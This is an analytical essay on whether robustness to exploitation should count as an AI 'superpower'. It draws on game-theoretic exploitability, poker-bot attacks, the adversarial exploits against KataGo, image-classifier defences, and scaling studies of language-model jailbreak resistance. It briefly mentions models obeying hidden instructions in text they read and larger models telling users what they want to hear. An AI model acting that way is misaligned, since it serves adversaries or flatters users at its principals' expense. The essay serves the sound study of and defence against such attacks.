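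Yudkowsky and Soares mock the kind of film in which a ten-year-old checkmates Carlsen by playing illogical moves that no professional would consider. The amateur victories over Go programs look a little like that scene, but the amateurs learned their strange strategy from a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a weak player shouldn't expect to stumble on a winning trick, but that doesn't protect a strong player from an opponent who has spent months looking for one.

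Efficiency relative to all of humanity, in every domain, would be a much stronger property. Arbital lists it as sufficient for anticipating any tactic that a human has thought of. If the comparison also covered everything people could discover with their software and months of study, human adversaries would have no predictable error to exploit. Another AI might still exploit the system with tactics that no human had thought of.

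An AI might also become dangerous long before it was efficient in this sense. A commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry objected that being smarter than humans in every way is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none of them. Another participant thought it very plausible that enough raw cognitive power would produce efficiency, but admitted that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less. In a discussion of Arbital's list of advanced-agent properties, a reader complained that its author seemed to switch between concentrating on extremely powerful agents and treating most of the key difficulties as arising at intermediate levels of power, when systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. At those levels, a system may still be worse at finding its own flaws than the people studying it.

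## The view that robustness qualifies other abilities and is not one itself

Robustness describes how well a skill holds up under attack, so it gains a system nothing unless the system is already good at something. A pocket calculator is very hard to exploit, since nobody can lure it into a wrong sum by studying its behavior, yet it has no power over anyone. By contrast, an AI could use any one of Bostrom's six superpowers to gain something, such as money or stolen computers, that it could then use to acquire the rest. Similarly, a scout listing a goalkeeper's abilities would count not being fooled at penalties as part of saving them.

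People who take this view can agree that robustness matters in a contest and still object to making it a seventh superpower. Most of the arguments for their position come from writers who were discussing other questions, usually how to define intelligence, and applying them to a list of abilities that could give an AI power is a further step.

### Robustness has no single level

On this view, an entry on the list should describe the AI system alone, whereas robustness describes the system paired with an opponent who has certain access, tools and time. Calling a system robust means little without specifying the opponent, just as calling a watch waterproof means little without specifying a depth. For instance, how robust the Go program KataGo is depends on whether its opponent has learned the attack that uses rings of stones.

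But Bostrom's superpowers are relative too. An AI could lose the hacking superpower just because the security experts it faces had improved. Two papers from 2026 treat even ordinary skill as relative. In one, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. How general it is depends on which goals and environments one has in mind. They point out that people count as generally intelligent, although almost all human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

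In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Majumdar argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. If dependence on circumstances disqualified robustness from the list, it would also disqualify hacking and strategizing.

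This reply answers only part of the argument. An AI that hacks better than its rival against one company's experts will probably also do so against another company's. Rankings by robustness may be less stable. For example, the networks in the 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues withstood some kinds of attack but not others. A single entry for robustness would have to be based on one adversary, and choosing another could change the ranking.

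### One hostile task can set the score

A system's worst result is an obvious measure of its robustness, but Majumdar rejects this kind of scoring as a basis for defining AGI because it destroys any notion of degrees of generality. Suppose a system scores 0.9 out of 1 on 999 tasks and 0.1 on one other, so its average is just under 0.9 and its worst-case score is 0.1. If somebody adds a task designed to make the system score zero, the average barely moves, but the worst-case score falls to zero, the same as for a system that fails at everything. If the collection of tasks is broad enough, a guarantee that covers all of them is either unattainable or empty.

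One of Majumdar's theorems shows how this applies to contests, although the paper is about definitions and does not discuss power. In it, a person who can choose how often each task comes up can push the system's expected score down to its lowest score on any single task, and no further. The expected score is an average of the scores on each task, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. The person reaches that minimum by setting the worst task every time, just as the rival kickers paused before every penalty.

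An opponent with unlimited choice could always put the computer in a desert with no electricity. Against such an opponent, a robustness entry would probably be close to zero for every system, so it would be useless for comparing them.

The natural reply is to limit the adversary's means. The rules of Go already do this, because an opponent can create only positions that legal moves can reach. Outside games, a forecaster has to specify the limits. Majumdar gives the system a budget of computing power, memory, practice attempts, time and tool use, and a forecaster could set a similar budget for the adversary. The score would then cover only the failures that such an adversary could find and cause.

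Majumdar rejects an unlimited worst-case score but includes robustness within stated limits in the definition of AGI. It is one of five core requirements, alongside breadth, adapting to new tasks, learning from earlier tasks and coping with combinations of tasks. The requirement covers a specified set of changes to a task, such as rewording it or adding noise to what the system observes. A system is robust if each of these changes lowers its score by no more than a set amount, on all but a set share of tasks. The paper therefore gives little support for leaving robustness off a list of abilities.

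The "set share of tasks" is a problem in a contest, however, because an adversary would look for the tasks it excludes. Majumdar also proposes a score that allows for a few failures, the level a system reaches on, say, at least 99% of tasks. In the example above that score is 0.9, because it ignores the one bad task. A 99% score would also miss KataGo's weakness against rings of stones, which are rare in ordinary games. A forecaster who tolerates some failures should measure the tolerated share over the tasks an adversary would set.

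Majumdar also makes a stronger claim, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the claim were true in general, a robustness score would be of little use even against weak adversaries. But suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on none. If somebody replaces 1% of the tasks with impossible ones, the system still qualifies.

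### Strange failures

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. Their main example is an image program that might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after a tiny change to the picture. They argue that such mistakes reveal a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people, and don't prove that the program has understood nothing, as some critics claim. Nobody thinks illusions show that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that failures in seemingly obvious tasks do not, on their own, show that an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence.

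Someone could use this to argue that robustness doesn't belong on a list of abilities, since strange failures are such weak evidence of how able a system is. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel were writing about intelligence, and the argument is weaker when applied to power. They are partly concerned with fairness, and suggest that calling a language model unintelligent because its server fails in a desert without a power source is like a dolphin blaming people for being poor at life in the sea. A rival has no reason to be fair, and will try to cut off the electricity if that would win the contest.

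A strange failure reduces a system's power if an opponent can cause it when something important is at stake. Mislabelling a strawberry in a laboratory does no harm, but a similar mistake in a weapon's targeting system could lose a battle if the enemy could paint the right pattern on its tanks. A system could therefore be highly intelligent by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's standard and still lose to a less intelligent opponent. Part of their conclusion still applies to power, since we can infer little about a system's power from a bizarre error until somebody has shown that an opponent could cause it and gain from it.

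The difference between intelligence and power also changes how to read one piece of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. The paper found that image programs that seem to have been fooled are responding consistently to features of the picture that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count this in the programs' favour, as a sign of reasonable behaviour by an alien process. But the consistency also makes the programs easier to exploit, because an opponent can learn to produce a consistent error more easily than plan around a random one.

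Their wider theory better supports the idea that robustness shouldn't have a single entry. They argue that combining performance on many kinds of task into one measure of intelligence requires arbitrary weights. One formula might put a system at level 3.56, while another about as plausible gives a very different result. A general robustness score would have the same problem. Whoever compiled it would have to decide how a weakness for flattery compares with a blind spot in military planning, and the answer would depend on which one the next opponent could exploit.

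Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn enthusiasts that a high score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad ability. By the same reasoning, a high average score at hacking doesn't justify assuming that the system is hard to exploit while it hacks. So a forecaster who accepts their theory has a reason to record weaknesses, even if not as an ability.

### Whether removing the last flaw matters

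Another argument comes from an unsigned comment in the archived discussion of Arbital's entry on efficiency, the property of making no error that a given opponent could predict. The commenter thought that nothing fundamental changes about the safety problem, a system's economic value or most other things of interest when the system becomes smarter than humans in every way. The comment was part of a dispute about whether corporations are a good comparison for advanced AI, and it did not mention lists of abilities. If the same reasoning applies to such lists, an entry for having no exploitable flaws would mark a milestone of little importance.

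This is a good argument against treating robustness as something a system either has or lacks, but not against measuring it by degrees. A system whose weaknesses take a lot of effort to find is safer from its rivals than one whose weaknesses take little, even if both are far from flawless.

The commenter also allowed one exception, saying that becoming smarter in every way is a fundamental threshold for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". The commenter may have been thinking mainly of ordinary work, but the outcome of a contest between people and an AI depends almost entirely on whether people can still do anything useful against it.

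Another participant replied that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain wouldn't be relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. The Go results make this reply less convincing. KataGo is very strong without being efficient relative to a prepared amateur, so an AI might also gain power without being efficient in that sense.

### Exploitable people and states

The people and organisations that hold power now are all open to manipulation. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that companies often seem strategically dumber than their own chief executives, that executives are sometimes lazy in the face of competition, and that employees won't go to any lengths to keep the company alive. The page uses these failings to distinguish companies from superintelligences. Although the page doesn't make this point, they can also serve as evidence that power doesn't require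 robustness to exploitation, since large companies control a great deal of money and labour in spite of them.

States can be fooled as well. By 1944 the British had secretly controlled Germany's spies in Britain for years, yet Germany still held most of western Europe. Being exploitable had not stopped it from gaining power or keeping it for a time. But the weakness mattered a great deal once the Allies were ready to exploit it. That year they used double agents and an imaginary army to persuade German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais, which kept German divisions away from Normandy when they were needed there.

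History shows that exploitable people and organisations can hold power among rivals who are about as exploitable as they are. It is weaker evidence about an AI whose opponents can study a copy of it. A person's rivals are usually other people with similar weaknesses, so the weaknesses partly cancel out. Organisations add protection. A company may require two signatures on a large payment, and a trick that works on one manager may fail on her colleague. Identical copies of an AI would share the same blind spot, so asking a second copy to approve the payment might not help. An adversary with a copy of an AI could also privately test a very large number of lies on it, which nobody can do with a president.

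### Alternatives to a new entry

Someone who rejected a seventh superpower could give each of the existing six a second figure for performance against an adversary. The goalkeeper's entry would be three penalties saved in ten against ordinary kickers and none in ten against those who have seen the film. Listing the figures together shows how much of her skill is left when kickers exploit her weakness. The second figure would need a note on who the adversary was and how well prepared, because a more determined one might lower it further.

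A second figure works less well for a weakness that affects many skills. If an AI obeys any instruction hidden in the text it reads, an opponent could use this to spoil its hacking, persuasion and planning. This would lower several figures, but the list would not show that they fell because of the same flaw.

A separate list of vulnerabilities would handle this better. The European code of practice already lists some vulnerabilities separately from capabilities, though they mainly concern guardrails and theft. A list meant for predicting contests would record what triggers each failure, how hard it is to find, what the system loses and how quickly somebody could repair it. The goalkeeper's entry would be her response to the pause in the run-up, which any coach with film of her could discover and she might unlearn in a few weeks of practice. Such a list can include only known flaws. A short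 list might mean that the system is robust or that nobody has looked hard, so it would also have to record who searched, for how long and with what access.

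## How robustness can be defined and measured

In a small enough game, robustness has an exact definition because a computer can work out the best possible reply to a strategy and how much that reply would win. In larger games, and outside games, researchers have to attack the system and infer its robustness from the results, which is much less reliable.

### Exploitability

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates the underlying idea with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A player who prepares for the worst-case opponent takes the pawn.

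Exploitability applies this reasoning to a whole strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game is the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. A best response is whatever strategy wins the most against a particular opponent. Then:

exploitability = value of the game − the strategy's average payoff against its best response

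*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of exploitability from the opponent's side. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only if the strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching alone.

For example, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, scoring one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. It plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each, against a population that plays rock 20%, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against these opponents, rock gains 0.40 a game on average (0.60 − 0.20), paper loses 0.40 and scissors breaks even. The agent's average is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.10 a game. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the agent half the time and loses to it a quarter of the time,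 so the agent loses 0.25 a game on average. No other strategy does better against the agent. The value of the game is zero, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

| Strategy (rock/paper/scissors) | Average gain against the population | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 50/25/25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 25/50/25 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The middle two strategies are equally exploitable, yet one beats the population and the other loses to it. Always playing rock earns the most against these opponents but is as exploitable as a strategy can be. Uniform play breaks even on average against any opponent, even people who play scissors far too often.

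Some games favour one side, so the definition starts from the value of the game rather than from zero. Kubicek and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins one point if both choose heads, two if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. By choosing heads two thirds of the time, the first player can guarantee an average of 2/3 of a point per round. Choosing heads only half the time still guarantees an average of at least 1/2 a point, but gives the player an exploitability of 1/6. An exploitable player can therefore still win on average, but by less than it could have guaranteed.

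The definition has a narrow scope. Schmid points out that in a two-player game, a perfect player who alternates seats can't lose on average to anyone, but that this guarantee disappears with three or more players. Struggles for power usually involve several parties, who can form alliances and may all lose together. Exploitability can't be calculated directly for these struggles, but it can serve as a model for other measures.

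### Adversaries with limited means

A best response assumes an opponent who knows the strategy exactly and can calculate the perfect reply, which few rivals can do. A more realistic measure uses the best reply that a particular adversary could find, given its computing power, access to the system and time to prepare.

Suppose a rival doesn't know how often the 50/25/25 agent plays each move, but watches it play once and then always plays whatever would have beaten that move. Half the time the rival sees rock, plays paper from then on, and gains an average of 0.25 a game. A quarter of the time it sees paper, plays scissors, and loses 0.25 a game. The remaining quarter of the time it sees scissors, plays rock, and breaks even. On average it gains about 0.06 a game. The agent's exploitability is still 0.25, but an adversary with this little access can expect to gain only a quarter of that. If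 it could watch hundreds of games first, it would gain nearly the full 0.25.

A score of this kind can only rise as the adversary's budget grows, and it can't exceed the full exploitability as long as everyone keeps to the rules. That condition matters for real systems. The uniform player has an exploitability of zero, but a computer playing that strategy will lose every game if the adversary can predict its random number generator. Exploitability covers flaws in a strategy, so anyone assessing a real system would also need to consider flaws in whatever carries the strategy out.

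### Measures for systems that nobody can solve

Go is far too large for anyone to calculate a best response. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) proposed three substitutes, which they thought could also be applied to more general systems.

Under one definition, a system is human-robust if it makes no serious mistake that an ordinarily competent person would avoid. The test imagines an observer who knows everything about the situation and can hand any decision to such a person. The system fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. The observer chooses when the person steps in because the person would otherwise have to predict the system's failures. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a Go beginner's urge to capture stones that are already lost, which can accidentally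 spoil an attack.

Replacing the ordinary player with a professional or a world champion would raise the standard. The Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested failed even when the comparison was with an amateur. The standard carries over fairly easily to other fields. For example, a hacking system that spent a week inside a decoy network would fail if any competent administrator would have recognised the decoy. But a system could pass and still be exploitable, because a strong adversary might find mistakes that people would make too.

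Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing needed to train an adversary that beats the system at some chosen rate, say 90% of games, while using no more computing per move than the system does. For a rate of 50%, it can't be higher than the amount used to train the system itself, since a copy would win half its games against the original. If the adversary has the system's weights, robustness at that rate is zero, because the adversary can run a copy without any further training.

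This measure is useful to forecasters because they can compare it with a rival's budget. However, no experiment can establish the smallest amount that would be enough. If researchers train a successful adversary for a million dollars, they have shown that a million is enough, but somebody may later do it for a thousand.

The remaining measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the system's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose computation per move stays fixed. If the extra computation helps much less against the adversary, the adversary has probably found a mistake that more computation can't easily correct.

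None of these measures accounts for how much damage a failure does, because losing a game of Go is always equally bad. For the forecasts described earlier, FAR.AI's researchers used a standard based on damage. They would count robustness as solved even if people could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. They would also tolerate an attacker temporarily diverting most of a system's resources, as long as this did no permanent harm and attackers eventually ran out of such tricks.

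That standard is better than a count of blunders for questions about power, but harder to test. Whether a loss is temporary depends on what the rival does with its gains, and nobody can confirm in a laboratory that attackers will run out of tricks. Losing 10% once may be tolerable, but the loss would be ruinous if the same trick worked on every trade.

### Skill and exploitability in poker

Poker researchers can state skill and exploitability in the same unit, thousandths of a big blind per hand. In two-player poker, the big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand. The other player puts in half as much, and they swap roles every hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 units half the time and 500 the other half, for an average of 750. Any program that loses more than this would do better by folding every hand.

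In 2016 the leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet as many of their chips as they like, were very close in skill. In that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 24 units a hand decided each match between the top three programs. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, asked how the same kind of program would do against an opponent that knew its strategy. They couldn't calculate a best response, because the game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so they devised an attack that needed less computation, called local best response.

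The attack starts by treating all the opponent's possible two-card hands as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, the attacker looks up how often the opponent's strategy would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and always raises with a strong one but only a quarter of the time with a weak one. After a raise, the chance that the opponent's hand is strong is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%.

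The attacker then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, calling costs 4, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Calling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4, or 1.6 chips. Suppose also that if the attacker raised by another 10, the opponent would fold half the time, and the attacker would have a 25% chance against the stronger hands that stayed in. Raising is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 14), or 2.25 chips, so the attacker raises.

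Since the attacker plays by the rules, it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives the attacker's best result against each of the four competition programs.

| Program | Units lost per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (second in 2016) | 4,020 |
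| Act1 (third in 2016) | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Every program lost more than four times as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to a shortcut. To make the game manageable, the programs treat similar hands as identical, but the attacker doesn't. The researchers couldn't test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, in time, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

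The competition results did not reveal this weakness. Slumbot lost only about 12 units a hand to the winner, but hundreds of times that to the attack. It also beat Act1 in their direct match, yet lost more to local best response than Act1 did. This reversal is suggestive but not conclusive, because the measured losses to local best response are minimums and a better attack might change the order.

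The attacker could also query the program for what it would do with every possible hand, which an ordinary opponent cannot do. The figures therefore describe what an adversary with a copy of the program could win. Someone who had only played against it would have to infer its strategy from the hands it showed.

The simpler game of limit hold'em, which fixes the size of every bet, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate a best response. A program called Polaris beat professionals at the two-player version in 2008. In 2015 another program, Cepheus, came so close to perfect play that Lisý and Bowling describe the game as essentially solved. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 processor-years to compute. So programs were beating professionals seven years before one was nearly impossible to exploit. Lisý and Bowling credit much of the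 progress in between to researchers being able to measure exploitability. Tournaments can't measure it because they only compare programs with one another.

### More recent results

The 2016 figures are out of date. Lisý and Bowling thought that closely approximating perfect play in no-limit hold'em would require a substantially different approach, and researchers soon developed one. DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, recalculates its strategy during play instead of looking everything up in a table prepared beforehand. According to Schmid, it became the first program to beat professionals at the no-limit game, in work published in 2017. That victory is evidence of skill, but the 2016 competition shows that winning alone doesn't establish how exploitable a program is.

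Extra thinking can make a program easier to exploit when players have hidden information. In the game of heads and tails, suppose the first player starts with the perfect strategy, then reconsiders on the assumption that the second player is also playing perfectly. Against that opponent, heads and tails are both worth 2/3 of a point, so the first player might choose heads every time. A second player who noticed would always choose tails, and the first player would win nothing. Reconsidering has raised the first player's exploitability from zero to 2/3.

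A program that revises its strategy during a game can avoid becoming more exploitable by allowing for the possibility that its opponent has been playing differently than it assumed. It calculates the new strategy as if the opponent could choose between continuing and taking a fixed reward, equal to what the opponent could have won against the original strategy. If the program solves this modified problem exactly, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Programs can't do this in very large games, so Kubicek and colleagues developed an approximate version that uses neural networks.

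They also proved a limit on how much damage further training can do when the program pays a penalty for departing from its original strategy. If training covers the whole game, the new exploitability is at most

*ε* + *R*√(4*ε*/*η*)

where *ε* is the exploitability of the original strategies, *R* is the largest payoff and *η* is the strength of the penalty. Perfect strategies stay perfect, because the whole expression is zero when *ε* is zero. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With *R* and *η* both equal to 1, an exploitability of 0.01 could grow to 0.21. The limit can also fail if the program retrains on only part of the game, as it would during play.

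Kubicek and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly only in small test games, where their method substantially improved weak strategies and barely harmed strong ones. For large games, they relied on results against other programs, such as winning over 80% of Battleship games against an opponent that did no extra computation. Ten years after the poker tests, researchers still have no exact measurement for the games that most resemble real conflicts.

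Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, is one such case. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They chose a long match of 20 games partly to give him a chance to find weaknesses. They told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so he could prepare, and paid him a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

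This is better evidence of robustness than an ordinary match, since a very strong player was trying to exploit a fixed target and evidently didn't find a reliable way to do so. His one win doesn't suggest an exploit, because good Stratego involves a lot of bluffing and chance. But 20 games gave him very little access compared with the poker attack, which played 100,000 hands per test and could look up the program's strategy at every step. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train, so a rival with a copy could probably afford a far more thorough search for weaknesses than a person can make in three weeks.

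### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack could mean either that the system is robust or that the attack was poor. Lisý and Bowling, for example, tested a poker program that didn't group its cards but considered only a few sizes of bet. Local best response, restricted to the same bets, lost 536 units a hand to it. A tester who stopped there might have called the program unexploitable, but a full best response with the same restriction won 90 units a hand. When allowed 56 different bets in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403.

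Small choices by the attacker also had large effects on the results against the competition programs. The attacker won 5,062 units a hand from Hyperborean 2013 when it waited until the third round to bet, but only 619 when it used all 56 bets from the first round, less than the program would have lost by folding. The early bets made the program fold before it had put much money into the pot.

One way to judge an attack is to try it on a system whose weakness is already known. Lisý and Bowling tested local best response on a poker program that calls every bet. The best strategy against this program is to wait for all the cards, then bet everything whenever you are more likely to win than lose. You would bet on half the hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing one quarter, so your average gain per hand would be a quarter of your chips, or 50 big blinds if each player starts with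 200. Local best response won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in any round and 49 when it bet only in the last two. These results give testers a reason to distrust the version that can bet early.

Sometimes the result itself shows that an attack has gone wrong. Exploitability can't be negative, so the attacker's loss of 536 units didn't measure how exploitable the program was. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described a similar case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to people working on AI alignment. A paper at a leading security conference had presented a defence for an image classifier that labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. The usual attack calculates which small changes to a picture would increase the classifier's error and then makes them. When Carlini ran the paper's own version of this attack, accuracy rose to about 100%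 on the pictures he tried. He reasoned that the opposite changes should make the classifier worse, so he reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini said this worried him because image classifiers are the easiest case. Anyone who can train one can use nearly the same calculation to attack it, and he believed he could check a new defence in two days. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in a decade and still published defences that trivial attacks could break. For a language model, testers have no formula for what counts as a failure, such as giving instructions for a bomb, and they can't change words by tiny amounts as they can pixels. He thought nobody knew how to check a defence for language models reliably. He said text might be easier to defend than images, but he wouldn't be able to tell whether somebody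 had succeeded.

Broader checks have found the same pattern as his example. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with a fixed set of four attacks. All but one of the models did worse than their makers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. That set of attacks became a standard test, but it also overstated robustness, though to a lesser degree. Researchers later devised a stronger attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defences.

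A tester can also use a strong attack of the wrong kind. Talluri examined ten image classifiers whose published scores covered only one type of attack, in which every pixel may change slightly. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several types of attack, and 23.5 points lower against whichever type hurt each classifier most. The most damaging type was consistently one that limits the total change to the picture, which lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The exact figures need confirming, because this is a preprint by one independent researcher and its abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, which was 11.2. But the direction agrees with an earlier study that Talluri cites, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When each model faced the attack that hurt it most, its accuracy fell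 below random guessing.

The worst figure is the relevant one for a contest, but it covers only the types of attack that the testers thought to include. A mathematical proof can, in principle, rule out every attack within stated limits. But it covers nothing outside those limits, and the software that produces it can be faulty. Talluri mentions a test that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

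### Stating a robustness claim

Because the result depends so much on the test, "this system is robust" is too vague to be useful. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), an audited claim of robustness has to identify the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should do so and the result that would count as a pass. Evidence from one kind of condition doesn't establish robustness under another. For example, a classifier that works on foggy pictures may still fail on pictures that somebody has deliberately altered.

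The auditor should also disclose what access they had, because whatever they couldn't examine limits what they can conclude. The audit should be repeated when the system changes or new attacks appear, since old evidence may no longer apply.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, that auditors consider outside components and services the system depends on. The survey shows that people in the field find the list sensible, although fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

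The poker results can already be stated in roughly this form. Slumbot's 2016 version lost about 4,020 units a hand, give or take 115, to an attacker that could query its whole strategy and chose among four actions in the last two rounds. The equivalent claim for Ataraxos is that it scored 85%, counting draws as half, against one world champion who had 20 games and three weeks to find a weakness. Ataraxos has the more reassuring record, but its adversary had much less access and fewer resources. Nobody could fairly rank the two programs by robustness until similarly equipped adversaries had attacked both.

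## Whether language models and agents become harder to exploit as they improve

Language models allow a fairer comparison of robustness than Slumbot and Ataraxos do, because developers release them in families whose members differ mainly in size, and researchers can run the same attacks on every member. A larger model might resist attacks better without any preparation, and it might also gain more from adversarial training. But attackers benefit from extra computing power too, and if they gain faster than defenders, models could become easier to exploit even as they improve.

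Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) examined all three possibilities in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, an older model family built for research, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights), and Qwen2.5, a newer and stronger family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

In most of the tasks, the models made simple classifications, deciding whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, whether two passwords matched, or whether one word was longer than another. Two harder tasks drew on people's judgements about which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. A seventh task, used only with Qwen2.5, tested whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests.

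The researchers attacked the models with three automated methods of different strength and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make a system do what the adversary wants. They counted only examples the model had got right before the attack. If a model misjudges an email without any interference, counting that mistake as a successful attack would confuse average-case skill with robustness.

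### Size without special training

Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, the strongest attack method succeeded in almost every attempt against the smallest Pythia model but in fewer than 20% against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, larger models were not visibly harder to attack, even though the largest was clearly better at the task itself, answering 96% of ordinary questions correctly compared with 88% for the smallest.

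The word-length result is the study's clearest evidence that skill can rise without robustness, though the other Pythia results show that the two can also rise together. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed. Larger models were more robust when judging film reviews and harmless replies, but not when sorting spam.

Robustness improved steadily with model size only on the refusal task. The models in that task had already had safety training, though, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it. If so, the improvement came from the training and wouldn't appear in a large model that lacked it.

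Other researchers' results are also mixed. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected findings on how risks change with model size. In one study, chat models trained on human feedback became harder for testers to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were more easily corrupted by bad training data, and several studies found them more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five sizes of one family, so each is weak evidence, but together they make it unlikely that size improves every kind of robustness at once.

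### What larger models gain from adversarial training

Developers rarely release a model without some safety training, so its robustness after that training matters more in practice. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added the results to a pool, and trained their classifiers on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples.

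Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power in total because each calculation with a large model takes more. Any larger models that started out more robust kept their advantage but didn't extend it, since small models improved roughly in proportion.

An adversary may use an attack that the defender never trained against, and larger models resisted such attacks better only in some cases. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, whatever their size. When the researchers changed the form of the strong attack slightly, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When they changed it more, no model resisted it reliably. Training against only a weak attack barely helped large models resist a strong one.

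So a larger model is better at extending what it has learned to similar attacks, within limits. This helps against an opponent who makes small changes to a known exploit, but extra size would do little against a rival with the means to look for an entirely new one.

### Whether attackers gain faster

For the spam task, Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, given how much the defender had used for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. If both doubled, the attacker would succeed more often. Defenders did even worse against an attack they hadn't trained for.

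An invented example shows how defenders could still come out ahead. Suppose an attacker needs resources equal to the square root of the defender's. A defender who uses 100 units forces the attacker to use 10, and one who uses 400 forces the attacker to use only 20. Now suppose a much larger model is inherently harder to attack, so that every attack takes 30 times the resources. Against 400 units of defence, the attacker would need 600. For any one model, quadrupling the resources used on extra training still only doubles what the attacker needs, but the larger model takes more resources to attack than to defend.

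The researchers saw the beginning of such a shift, as the attacker's advantage shrank when models grew. They projected that sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, since attackers kept their advantage at every model size in the study. The researchers also point out that larger models are more attractive targets because they are more capable.

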